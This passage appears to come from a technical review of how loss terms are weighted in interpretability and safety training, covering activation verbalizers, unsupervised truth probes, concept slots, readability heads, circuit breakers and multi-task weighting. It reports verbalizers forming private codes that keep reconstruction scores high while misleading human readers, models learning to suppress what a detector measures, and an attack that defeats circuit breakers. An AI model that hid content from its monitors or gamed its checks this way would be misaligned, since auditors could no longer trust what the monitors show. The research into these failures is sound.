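Rewriting whole explanations gave similar results. Paraphrasing kept 89% of the score, shuffling the words kept 37%, and masking the content words kept only 4%. Dingeto concludes that the score reflects the gist of the text. An informal experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B seems to contradict this. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations lowered FVE by 0.22, while replacing the abstract descriptions lowered it by only 0.07. But replacing every name at once can have a large effect even if each name matters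 little, because it also changes the subject. If Bing Maps becomes a payment company, for example, the explanation no longer indicates that the text is about maps.

### Private codes

Dingeto found a different problem in artificial stories, where the truth is known exactly. He trained small language models on stories made from a template with five blanks: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA read an activation from after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity and ending had.

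In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. In the explanation, she was at a market with a mirror and then painted, yet the explanation scored 0.94. Changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, while changing the correct name, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstructor was relying on the false words, including "paint", which refers to a part of the story that the activation can't contain.

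All five standard runs produced codes, which are words that help the reconstructor without having their ordinary meaning. To confirm this, Dingeto gave the explanations to another reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. The share of grounded claims in the coded blanks fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded. If the second reconstructor were just weaker overall, the true claims would have stopped being grounded too.

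Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French, and FVE fell only slightly. These tests would catch a code that depends on exact wording or order, but not one where "market" stands for "forest", because the word still means "market" after a paraphrase or a translation.

Denamganaï proves that reconstruction scores can't rule out a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. If the verbalizer consistently swaps the meanings of words and the reconstructor swaps them back, every reconstruction score stays the same, but a human reader gets a different message. He found signs of a private code in the public NLA for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen, a reconstructor from a different family of NLAs did no worse than the original.

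In his tests, the codes were a smaller problem than the explanations' weakness at separating true accounts of a conversation from slightly false ones. He gave language models several accounts of a conversation, one true and the others altered in one or two claims, and had them rank the accounts. He scored the rankings from 0% (no better than with shuffled evidence) to 100% (perfect). Reading the explanation gave 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while reading the conversation itself gave 92–100%. The explanations were much better for deciding which of several conversations an activation came from, with scores of 58–74% for Qwen. NLA training rewards that kind of identification but doesn't require the text to rule out a similar but false account.

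### A different fidelity reward

Lek and colleagues reduced false claims without adding a term for truth. Their method, Flow-NLA, changes what counts as good reconstruction.

The standard reward compares h with a single best guess, so some useful information doesn't increase it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and we learn from a correct explanation that it is horizontal. The remaining options, left and right, still average to zero, so the lowest possible expected error is 2 with or without the explanation.

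Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor both the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" rules out up and improves the reconstruction. The verbalizer's reward is the sum of the negative errors over a range of noise levels, which approximates the log-probability of the activation given the text, up to a constant. In the example with four directions, the explanation receives a reward of about log 2, or 0.69 nats, because it halves the number of possibilities.

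The table compares the two rewards.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard / Flow | Writing defects per explanation, standard / Flow | True continuation chosen from ten, standard / Flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% / 71.9% | 1.63 / 0.99 | 97.6% / 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% / 60.8% | 1.38 / 0.89 | 96.2% / 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% / 72.8% | 1.50 / 0.75 | 96.0% / 95.4% |

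The explanations stayed about as useful overall, though slightly worse for predicting whether Qwen and Apertus would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Most claims were still unsupported. It is also unclear why the new reward helped, because it can still favor a false statement that makes the activation easier to predict. Lek and colleagues caution that the runs also differed in other ways. Still, the results suggest that some of the damage came from a poor measure of fidelity, which changing the weight on the KL penalty would not fix.

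### Rewarding true claims

The direct remedy is to add truth to the reward. Bazzani and Mossing did this for NLAs on Qwen3-8B that had already completed 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text, four continuations sampled from it, and the explanations, and gave each explanation a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The reward became

−e + β_f (s − 5)/4, with β_f = 0.0213.

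A score of 9 adds 0.0213 and a score of 1 subtracts the same amount. These small amounts matter because GRPO uses only the differences between explanations of the same activation, and their reconstruction errors differ little. The researchers chose β_f so that the new term accounted for about half of the variance in the reward. They phased it in over 25 steps and kept it constant for another 25.

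Claims about the source text became substantially more accurate. The only meaningful decline was in a test where the researchers added a concept to the target model's activations and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. The reward may have directly caused this decline, because an added concept doesn't appear in the source text, and a judge given only the text and its likely continuations may count a correct report of the concept as an error.

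The same limitation applies to the claims that auditors care about most. Under the judge's instructions, claims about the model's inner state receive neither reward nor penalty if the judge can't check them. A verbalizer could therefore become more accurate about the text without becoming more truthful about the model. Lek and colleagues decided against using the source text in training because it could steer explanations away from what the activation contains.

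Bazzani and Mossing limited the reward to 50 steps because an earlier version, which penalized false claims throughout training, made the explanations vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event at Cornell, an ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty was accurate but much less informative, describing an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university.

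Suppose a correct detail earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and a vague statement earns 0. Including a detail that is correct with probability p raises the expected score only if p − c(1 − p) is positive, which means c must be less than p/(1 − p). The Opus 4.6 NLA's details are correct 24% of the time, so c has to be below about 0.32. The verbalizer scores better by leaving details out if the penalty is larger than that, or if wrong details are penalized and correct ones earn nothing.

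In the short phase, the judge is instructed to give vague statements almost no credit, and the reconstruction reward also favors detail. Vagueness still rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. Giving the two terms equal variance set only their relative influence at each step. The researchers also had to choose when to stop training, and that choice limited how much detail the NLA's explanations lost in exchange for accuracy.

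Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding grounding instead of truth. Both raised the training score, but the share of grounded claims in a separate audit didn't change. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged sentences, which changed the units that the score counted. Choosing the most truthful of five explanations lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%. He therefore turned to RECAP, which trains the target model itself to keep chosen facts readable.

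The informal experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B used a check that takes less compute. It rewarded the share of names, numbers and similar items in the explanation that also appeared in the source text. Over 800 further steps, this share rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, while FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. Ten language-model judges preferred the new explanations 83.6% of the time. This suggests that names can become more accurate without making reconstruction worse. But the experiment covers one model, and its baseline was the NLA before the extra steps, so it doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from that of extra training. Exact matching also rewards a real name in a false sentence, but not a correct paraphrase.

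### When more reconstruction makes an NLA less useful

The length of training changes what an NLA's explanations contain, even without a factuality reward. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 runs across four versions of the method for 500 steps. Every test score improved greatly in the first 100 steps. After that, explanations kept improving at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to hide. But they became worse at indicating when a book was written and at naming a plausible method behind the answer to a math problem, even though reconstruction was still improving.

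The researchers suggest this happens because the limited text fills up with whatever best rebuilds the activation at one layer, which may displace information that an auditor would rather have. For example, in a variant that received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, the longest word-for-word quotation from the source averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the source, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for the full NLA. Copying the source would therefore earn much of the reconstruction reward while giving an auditor only information already in the transcript.

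## Probes and concept heads with added losses

A probe trained on labelled answers has one loss term, so there is nothing to balance. Researchers add terms when they have no labels, or when they want something besides correct answers, such as a separate latent for each concept. They can also add a loss to the target model's training to keep its activations readable, in which case the weight on that loss affects the target model as well as the probe.

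### Finding truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe for truth on unlabelled questions. They append "Yes" and then "No" to a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and record the target model's activation for each version. From each "Yes" activation they subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Its loss adds two terms with equal weight:

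consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the consistency term alone, a probe could minimize the loss by outputting 0.5 for everything, because the two probabilities would always add up to 1. With the confidence term alone, it could do so by outputting 0 for everything. Adding the two terms penalizes both solutions, although a probe that can't distinguish the two versions gets a slightly lower loss with 0.4 than with 0.5. Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy.

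On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the target models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on labels. CCS also stayed accurate when the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered one model's accuracy (UnifiedQA) from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to recover correct answers from the model's internals even when the model's own answers were wrong.

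### What the probe had learned

A perfect probe for truth brings both terms to zero, so the terms do not conflict, but many other probes also bring both to zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can do this. If the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for the rest, the loss is zero. No choice of weight can favor truth over such a property, because both terms are zero in either case.

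A linear probe can't represent every property, so the proof doesn't show which property it will learn in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, using the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Accuracy at predicting whether the review was positive fell to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy, and whether a probe did so depended only on its random starting values. In a more realistic test, the prompt included a character called Alice who thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

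The added word is the same in both versions of a question, so a probe that detects only that word would give p⁺ = p⁻. But a direction that is high for "Shed" with "positive" and for "Banana" with "negative" gives the two versions opposite answers. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes how irrelevant features can create such directions. Its method changes the data instead of the loss, by removing unwanted features from the activations before training the probe.

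The confidence term does more than rule out answers of 0.5. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7B with both loss terms and with each alone, using five datasets where CCS works well. Both terms together gave 87–100% accuracy, confidence alone 81–100%, and consistency alone only 60–70%. They then prevented the probe from answering 0.5 to everything by fixing the length of its direction and removing directions in which the training activations don't vary, but consistency alone still reached only 58–74%.

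One reason is that a direction along which activations hardly vary automatically has a low consistency loss. Suppose one direction gives the two versions scores of 3 and −2.8 before the conversion to probabilities, and another gives 0.02 and 0.01. The first separates the versions clearly and the second barely separates them. Yet the consistency loss is about 0.0001 for the first and 0.00006 for the second, so minimizing it alone would slightly favor the second. The confidence losses are 0.003 and 0.25, so adding them makes the total loss lower for the first.

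The confidence term therefore pulls the probe toward directions with high variance, even if they are unrelated to truth. Schouten and Bloem replace the two terms with a ratio that compares how far the paired scores are from canceling with how much the scores vary overall. Minimizing this ratio has an exact solution that needs no loss weight or random starting point and gives accuracy similar to CCS. The method can still find a property other than truth if the paired texts also differ in that property.

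Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, made the hidden trade-off explicit. For a direction of length 1, let D be the mean squared difference between the two scores in a pair, and M the mean square of their sum. Their loss is

λM − (1 − λ)D,

with λ between 0 and 1. A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the scores cancel, and a smaller one on separating them.

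| Probe | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| CCS | 71.1% |
| λ chosen to resemble CCS | 71.8% |
| First principal component of the differences (equivalent to λ = 0) | 73.1% |
| λ chosen for accuracy | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 86.7% |

On average, the balance built into CCS performed worse than dropping the consistency loss altogether. But Fry and colleagues needed labelled answers to find the best λ, and CCS was designed to work without them.

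### Reserving latents for concepts

With labels, researchers can decide in advance what a latent should stand for. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, added labelled concepts to an SAE. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,000 invented biographies and asked it about six kinds of fact, such as a person's university or birth date. Their SAE had 10,000 ordinary latents and six reserved ones, called slots, one for each kind of fact. They first trained it as an ordinary autoencoder for 100 epochs, then for 500 epochs with five loss terms.

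| Term | Weight | Stated reason for the weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction error | 1.0 | Preserve the information the model uses |
| Sparsity (L1 on the ordinary latents) | 0.001 | Avoid suppressing too many latents |
| Alignment (cross-entropy for the correct slot) | 1.0 | Tie each slot reliably to its concept |
| Orthogonality (squared covariance between slots and ordinary latents) | 0.01 | Keep concept information from spreading into other latents |
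| Value (cross-entropy for the first token of the answer) | 0.5 | Make slots informative without letting this term dominate |

The researchers ran only minimal checks for problems such as dead latents and did not tune the loss weights for the best results. In early experiments, a sparsity weight above 0.01 left too many latents dead and worsened reconstruction.

These weights are a poor guide to how strongly each term affects training. At the end of one run the value loss was 3.41 and the reconstruction loss 0.026, so with the stated weights the value term made up about 94% of the total. Much of the value loss is probably irreducible, because the value term predicts the answer from the strength of a single slot, and that one number has to distinguish hundreds of universities or employers.

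The sparsity weight of 0.001 is also smaller than it looks because, according to the paper's appendix, the loss averages L1 over the 10,000 ordinary latents and the squared error over the 768 entries of the activation. The standard SAE loss sums both, so the equivalent λ there is about 0.00008. For a second task, the researchers used 100,000 ordinary latents, which makes the same weight ten times weaker.

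They tested the three added terms by removing them one at a time. They measured how often the correct slot was the most active for questions with new phrasing. They also ran a swap test. For a question about someone's birth date, for example, they added the university slot's direction to the activation and checked whether GPT-2 named the person's university.

| Training loss | Correct slot | Successful swaps |
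| --- | --- | --- |
| All terms | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| Without alignment | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| Without orthogonality | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| Without value | 17.2% | 72.0% |

Chance for the first measure is 16.7%. Without orthogonality, the slots still identified most questions but could hardly change the answer, probably because ordinary latents carried the same information. The last row is surprising because the alignment loss trains exactly what the first measure tests, and the paper doesn't explain why accuracy fell to chance. That version also needed an added direction 50 times as strong to reach 72%. Removing a term shows that it matters, but not whether a weight of 0.5 is better than 0.1 or 2.

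Labelling the slots perfectly did not guarantee control over the model's answers. On questions that combine two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", the correct slot was always the most active, but at most 7.9% of swaps succeeded. The intervention changed only one position in one layer, while the answer also depended on information at other positions. The researchers caution that the one-to-one match between slots and concepts comes from their supervision and may not reflect how GPT-2 itself organizes the information.

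### Extra information in concept scores

A concept bottleneck model is trained on the sum of a loss for the answer and a weighted loss for the concepts. The model predicts the answer only from its predicted concepts, so the two losses can conflict if the concepts don't contain all the information the answer requires. The model can then encode extra information in the exact values of the concept scores, a problem known as leakage.

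Suppose a model has to tell crows from sparrows, which are equally common, and its only concept is "has wings". If the model gives both birds a score of 0.99, the concept loss is 0.010, but the final layer can only guess, so the answer loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the model gives crows 0.99 and sparrows 0.90, the concept loss rises to 0.058, but a final layer that can separate the two values brings the answer loss close to zero. The second set of scores gives a lower total loss unless the weight on the concept loss is above about 14.5.

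A higher weight reduces the leak but may not eliminate it. With scores of 0.99 and 0.98, leaking still lowers the total loss until the weight reaches about 137. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before the final layer would prevent the leak completely, but the answer would then be no better than guessing. The concept accuracy would look perfect in all of these cases, because every score is well above 0.5.

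AlignSAE's value term is designed to encourage something similar. The slot for "university" has to indicate that the question is about a university, but the value loss falls further if the slot's strength also varies with the specific university. Someone who reads the strength only as "how much this question concerns universities" would miss the information about which university it is.

### Training the target model to stay readable

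Another approach is to train a model together with its explanation. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) does this for images. One network hides part of each image, and a classifier learns from both the masked and the complete version. Training uses five equally weighted losses: two for classification, one that encourages similar internal vectors for both versions, one that encourages smooth masks, and one that encourages sparse masks.

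For the last term, Formby and colleagues compare the distribution of mask values with a target in which most values are near 0 or 1 and the mean is about 0.29. This term is lowest at a chosen amount of masking, so reducing it doesn't push the mask toward hiding everything. An L1 penalty would have been a poor choice because dimming the whole image lowers it without showing which pixels matter.

Dingeto, whose audit of verbalizers found that reconstruction depended on few of their specific claims, applies the idea to language models. His method, RECAP, adds linear heads to one layer of the target model and trains everything on

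language-modeling loss + w × head loss.

Dingeto trained the heads on Pythia-160M to predict which of a chosen set of words had appeared in the last 64 tokens and to identify the token eight positions back. Training the heads changes the model's activations, whereas training a probe on a frozen model does not. The heads could therefore score well just because they and the model had adapted to each other, so Dingeto trained fresh probes afterwards to measure what could be read from the activations.

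The table shows how well those probes detected the chosen words and how much the language-modeling loss per token increased compared with a control model. "Balanced" means the head loss gives extra weight to words when they are present.

| Chosen words | Head loss | w | Cost (nats) | Fresh-probe AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (control) | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
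| 64 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Unbalanced | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.79–0.81 |
| 64 | Unbalanced | 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.79–0.81 |
| 64 | Unbalanced | 0.03 | −0.003 | 0.79–0.81 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

Small differences in how much the language-modeling loss increases mean little, because most rows come from one run and the increase doesn't shrink steadily as w falls. For 64 balanced words, which Dingeto ran with three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from −0.015 to 0.034 nats. The increase for 512 words is large enough to matter, since 0.14–0.20 nats raises perplexity by 15–22%.

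The weight that works also depends on what the head predicts. With the unbalanced loss, the chosen words were no more readable than in the control once w fell to 0.3. The token eight positions back remained readable even at w = 0.03, where a fresh probe picked it from 64 candidates with 95% accuracy.

### Predicting "absent" every time

With 512 words and an unbalanced loss, the heads reached a low training loss, but newly trained probes recovered no information. Most words are absent from most passages, so the heads could keep the loss low by always predicting "absent".

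For example, suppose a word appears in 1% of passages. A head that always gives it a probability of 1% has an average cross-entropy of 0.056, compared with 0.69 for one that always predicts 50%. This removes 92% of the loss without using the activation, so learning to detect the word can lower the loss by at most another 0.056.

Class balancing multiplies the loss on rare cases so that, in total, they count as much as common ones. Here the multiplier is 100, the inverse of the word's 1% frequency. Always predicting 1% now gives a loss of 4.6, and the best constant prediction, about 50%, still gives 1.38. The head can get a low loss only by distinguishing passages that contain the word from those that don't. With balancing, fresh probes could read all 512 words.

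Part of the improvement may come from the larger effective weight. Dingeto capped the multiplier at 100, so with w = 0.1 a rare word's appearance can have a weight of 10 before averaging over the words, ten times its weight in the unbalanced run with w = 1. Because the loss is averaged over the words, each of 512 words has a weight of 1/512 at w = 1, less than the 0.3/64 that had already failed in the unbalanced runs.

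The last two rows of the table differ in both w and the number of words, but the weight per word is nearly the same (0.1/64 and 1/512). The worse result with 512 words probably comes mostly from keeping more words readable, although the loss for the earlier token also had ten times the weight.

The benefit faded when Dingeto continued training without the heads. AUC fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.83–0.85 within 250 steps and was close to the control after 2,000. Applying the head loss on every tenth step kept AUC at 0.85–0.90. A higher w during the first phase would not obviously help, because no term in the later loss preserves the gain.

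Readable content also need not affect what the model does. Changing the activations at the chosen layer barely altered the model's behaviour, which fits the earlier finding in *Decodability is Not Causality*. RECAP did not make other words easier to detect, but it did help a newly trained verbalizer. Of the words the verbalizer listed as being in the passage, 44% were actually there, compared with 6% for the control model.

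### Activations that move toward their reconstruction

Dingeto tried a more obvious way to make a model readable, which is to train its activations to match their own reconstructions. In small models trained on artificial stories, this erased content that probes could previously read.

Suppose an activation has two entries, (a, b), and the reconstruction preserves only the first, giving (a, 0). The squared error is b². If the activation is fixed, only a better reconstruction can reduce the error. If the target model can change too, it can reduce the error to zero by setting b to zero, which discards whatever b encoded.

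The erasure occurred at every loss weight Dingeto tested, up to 10, while the model's perplexity stayed the same. Freshly trained probes also lost accuracy, so the information had not just moved to a different direction. With a smaller weight, b shrinks more slowly, but its best value is still zero unless removing b raises another loss term. Detaching the activation would prevent the erasure, but then the loss would train only the reconstruction, not the target model.

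RECAP avoids the problem because its targets are facts about the text, which the model can't change. More generally, penalizing a detector's output can train a model to lower that output without removing what the detector was meant to find.

### Changing the weights on a schedule

Safety training can also use losses on activations. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a copy of a language model to disrupt the activations behind harmful answers while keeping ordinary ones intact. The original model stays frozen for comparison. If r and r′ are the activations of the original and the copy, the two losses are

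rerouting = max(0, cos(r, r′)), on harmful answers,

retention = ‖r − r′‖, on ordinary conversations.

The rerouting loss turns the copy's activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original model's, and the retention loss keeps the copy's activations on ordinary text close to the original's. Both losses act on the same parameters, so they conflict wherever harmful and ordinary text produce similar activations. Zou and colleagues give an example schedule for T training steps, in which the weights at step t are α(1 − t/2T) for rerouting and αt/2T for retention.

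| Point in training | Rerouting weight | Retention weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | α | 0 |
| Halfway | 0.75α | 0.25α |
| End | 0.5α | 0.5α |

A low retention weight is safe at the start because the copy is identical to the original, so the retention loss is zero. The weight grows as there is more damage to prevent. The constant α multiplies both terms, so it affects the size of each step but not the balance. Because the two losses have different scales, equal weights at the end don't mean equal importance.

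Once the cosine reaches zero, the rerouting loss and its gradient are also zero, and only the retention loss still acts on that example. The researchers also tried pushing harmful activations toward a large random vector, as an earlier method for removing hazardous knowledge had done, but this required extensive tuning of the vector's length. They found that the cosine version gave the best balance between safety and ability.

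The choice of retention data also matters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused many harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues added examples of refusals to the retention data to keep training from damaging this behaviour. A higher weight on the retention loss can protect behaviour missing from its data only by keeping the whole model close to the original.

The average rate of harmful compliance across nine kinds of attack and a test with no attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell by less than 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Schwinn (2024) later reached a 100% success rate in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* with a modified attack that directly adjusts the vectors representing the input, which requires access that ordinary users don't have.

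## Whether adaptive weights beat a tuned fixed weight

Most direct comparisons between adaptive and fixed weights come from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. The results conflict, largely because some researchers tuned their fixed weights much more carefully than others.

### The case for adapting

*Quantifying Task Priority for Multi-Task Optimization* (Jeong and Yoon, 2024) gives the usual argument for adaptive weights. When the gradients of two tasks oppose each other, the larger one determines the direction of the update, and a task with a much larger loss can dominate the training of the whole network. GradNorm and uncertainty weighting adjust for differences in size. Other methods also take direction into account. MGDA (the multiple gradient descent algorithm) finds the weights, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible.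 For gradients of (4, 0) and (0, 2), these weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and a descent step using the combined gradient, (0.8, 1.6), lowers both losses equally. A step using the plain sum lowers the first loss four times as fast as the second. PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes another task's gradient.

*MAdam* states that MGDA, PCGrad and similar methods still take a weighted sum of the gradients, with detached weights that change at every step. The dispute is therefore whether changing the weights achieves anything that a good constant weight would not.

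Jeong and Yoon claim to prove that updating each group of shared parameters using only the task that matters most to that group lowers the weighted loss more than following the weighted gradient does. This is impossible for small steps of equal length, because the weighted loss falls fastest along its own negative gradient. Any advantage would have to come from a longer step, which a higher learning rate also provides.

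### Fixed sums with proper tuning

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) traced the trade-off front between translating English into French and into Chinese. They trained 54 small models, one for each combination of nine fixed mixes of the two languages and six learning rates. They then trained models of the same size, for the same number of steps, with five multi-task optimization methods, including MGDA, GradNorm and PCGrad. None of these beat the front from the fixed mixes. In most runs the adaptive weights barely moved, so the methods were using nearly fixed weights.

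The adaptive methods did worse with French and Romanian, which had far less training data. They settled near equal weights, while a fixed mix of roughly 30% and 70% gave the best test results on both languages at once.

The adaptive methods also took more compute. Computing a separate gradient for each task cut training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model four times as deep, trained on a fixed sum, ran at about the same speed and improved both translations.

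*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tests a plain sum of the losses, with equal, untuned weights and standard regularization to limit overfitting. On three image datasets and two sets of robot-control tasks, none of five specialized methods consistently did better. With 50 robot tasks, training took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with three of the other methods. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialized methods help mainly by limiting overfitting. MGDA, for example, stops wherever the gradients can cancel, which may be well short of the lowest total loss.

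Results on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no questions, show how much the experimental set-up matters. The table gives average error rates in percent. Xin and colleagues collected most of them from other papers.

| Source of the figures | Fixed sum | MGDA | GradNorm | PCGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper that applied MGDA to deep networks | 9.62 | 8.25 | 8.44 | – |
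| Paper that introduced a rival, GradDrop | 8.71 | 10.82 | 8.68 | 8.72 |
| Paper that introduced another rival, IMTL | 9.99 | 9.96 | 10.08 | 10.01 |
| Kurin and colleagues | 9.1 | 9.78 | – | 9.07 |
| Xin and colleagues, test images | 9.23 | 9.53 | – | 9.35 |
| Xin and colleagues, validation images | 8.73 | 9.24 | – | 8.89 |

MGDA's reported ranking ranges from best to worst. Xin and colleagues suspect that poorly tuned baselines are one reason, and that some papers also reported scores on the validation images used to decide when to stop training. In their own runs, reporting scores this way was enough to make the fixed sum look half a point better.

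More recent results support tuned fixed weights but not equal ones. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) compared ten adaptive methods with the best of 20 sets of fixed weights. The table shows the average change in error relative to using a separate network for each task, so negative numbers are better.

| Method | Driving scenes (NuScenes) | Street scenes (CityScapes) | Rooms (NYUv2) |
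| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal fixed weights | 1.14% | 10.62% | 0.97% |
| Best of 20 fixed weights | −0.44% | −1.42% | −6.73% |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0.95% | 5.69% | −3.06% |
| GradNorm | 1.07% | 12.11% | 0.96% |
| Best adaptive method for that dataset | 0.63% | −0.92% | −6.35% |

The tuned fixed weights won on all three datasets, though never by much over the best adaptive method, which was different each time. Searching for those weights also took a lot of compute. A single run on the driving scenes took 156 hours, so 20 runs would take more than 3,000. Someone with only enough compute for one run has to compare the adaptive methods with an untuned fixed weight, and several of them look good in that comparison.

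Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights were good enough on street scenes, where one loss was about ten times the other. But they allowed a different checkpoint for each metric, which can hide a poor compromise between tasks. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models for street scenes gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2.

AutoScale uses the first fifth of training to find weights that balance the gradients, then fixes them. It performed nearly as well as the searched weights. Across 19 sets of fixed weights, runs with more equal gradient norms also did better. For tasks that a network can mostly learn together, weights that equalize the gradient norms therefore seem to be a reasonable first guess for fixed weights.

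### Results that no fixed weight selects

Minimizing a weighted sum of losses can't reach points in a non-convex part of the Pareto front. Suppose training could end with losses of (1, 10), (6, 6) or (10, 1). With a weight of λ on the second loss, the totals are 1 + 10λ, 6 + 6λ and 10 + λ. The middle result has the lowest total only if λ is both above 1.25 and below 0.8, so no weight selects it.

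Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) prove in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that such gaps occur even in two-layer linear networks. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can fit every task as well as possible, and the front is a single point. If the layer is narrower, the tasks compete. With only one shared unit, fixed weights can reach the whole front only if flipping the signs of some tasks' targets can remove every negative correlation between the tasks' best predictions. Three tasks whose best predictions are all negatively correlated with one another don't meet this condition, because any combination of flips leaves at least one negative pair.

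In one experiment, a network with one shared unit had to predict the torques of three robot arms. Training it with 100,000 random sets of fixed weights mostly produced results that were good at one or two tasks and poor at the rest. MGDA and a faster version of it found balanced results that none of the fixed weights had reached.

Moving weights can settle at a point inside a smooth dent in the trade-off curve because the gradients still cancel there. Under a fixed weighted sum, such a point is like the top of a ridge, and a small disturbance sends training down one side. MGDA stays there because it recomputes its weights. The ratio of gradient norms left the one-latent example wherever it started for the same reason. That behaviour is useful here, but the researcher still doesn't choose the stopping point, and each version of MGDA gave one result.

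Uncertainty weighting doesn't have this advantage. When its weights are optimal, it minimizes the sum of the log losses, and the minimum of that sum is also the minimum of a fixed weighted sum in which each weight is 1/L, with L measured at that point. In the example, the products of the losses are 10, 36 and 10, so the middle result loses by an even wider margin. *SIMS* (2026) also lists uncertainty weighting among the weighted sums that can miss part of the front.

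Changing the form of the objective is a more direct solution. Tchebycheff scalarization minimizes the largest weighted loss instead of the total. In the example, the largest weighted losses are 10, 6 and 10, so it selects the middle result. A smoothed version was the most robust choice for strongly dented fronts in *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark, but it did worse than the tuned fixed weights on all three datasets in *AutoScale*. For an SAE, a cap on L0 is simpler, and a built-in limit such as TopK can keep the SAE inside a dent.

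Hu and colleagues also suggest choosing at random between two trained networks. Using the first and third results half the time each gives average losses of (5.5, 5.5), both lower than the middle result's. With SAEs this would produce the desired average L0, but a reader would get some descriptions that were too short and others too long.

Their proofs cover only linear networks whose shared layers are either very narrow or one unit too narrow. They don't dispute the translation results, and they say nobody has yet explained why fixed sums work so well on real networks.

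### From several tasks to one description

Variational autoencoders are a closer match for SAEs, because their reconstruction and KL terms are opposed. In *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning*, Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues (2026) trained them on CelebA with weights of 1 and 0.00025. They scored the reconstructed images by FID, which measures how far the images' statistics are from those of real photographs.

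The fixed sum had an FID of 79.0, and plain MGDA had 296.2. Dividing each gradient by its loss before applying MGDA improved the FID to 46.6. But this version's updates pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the fixed sum's (cosine similarity 1.0), so the two seemed to differ only in step size.

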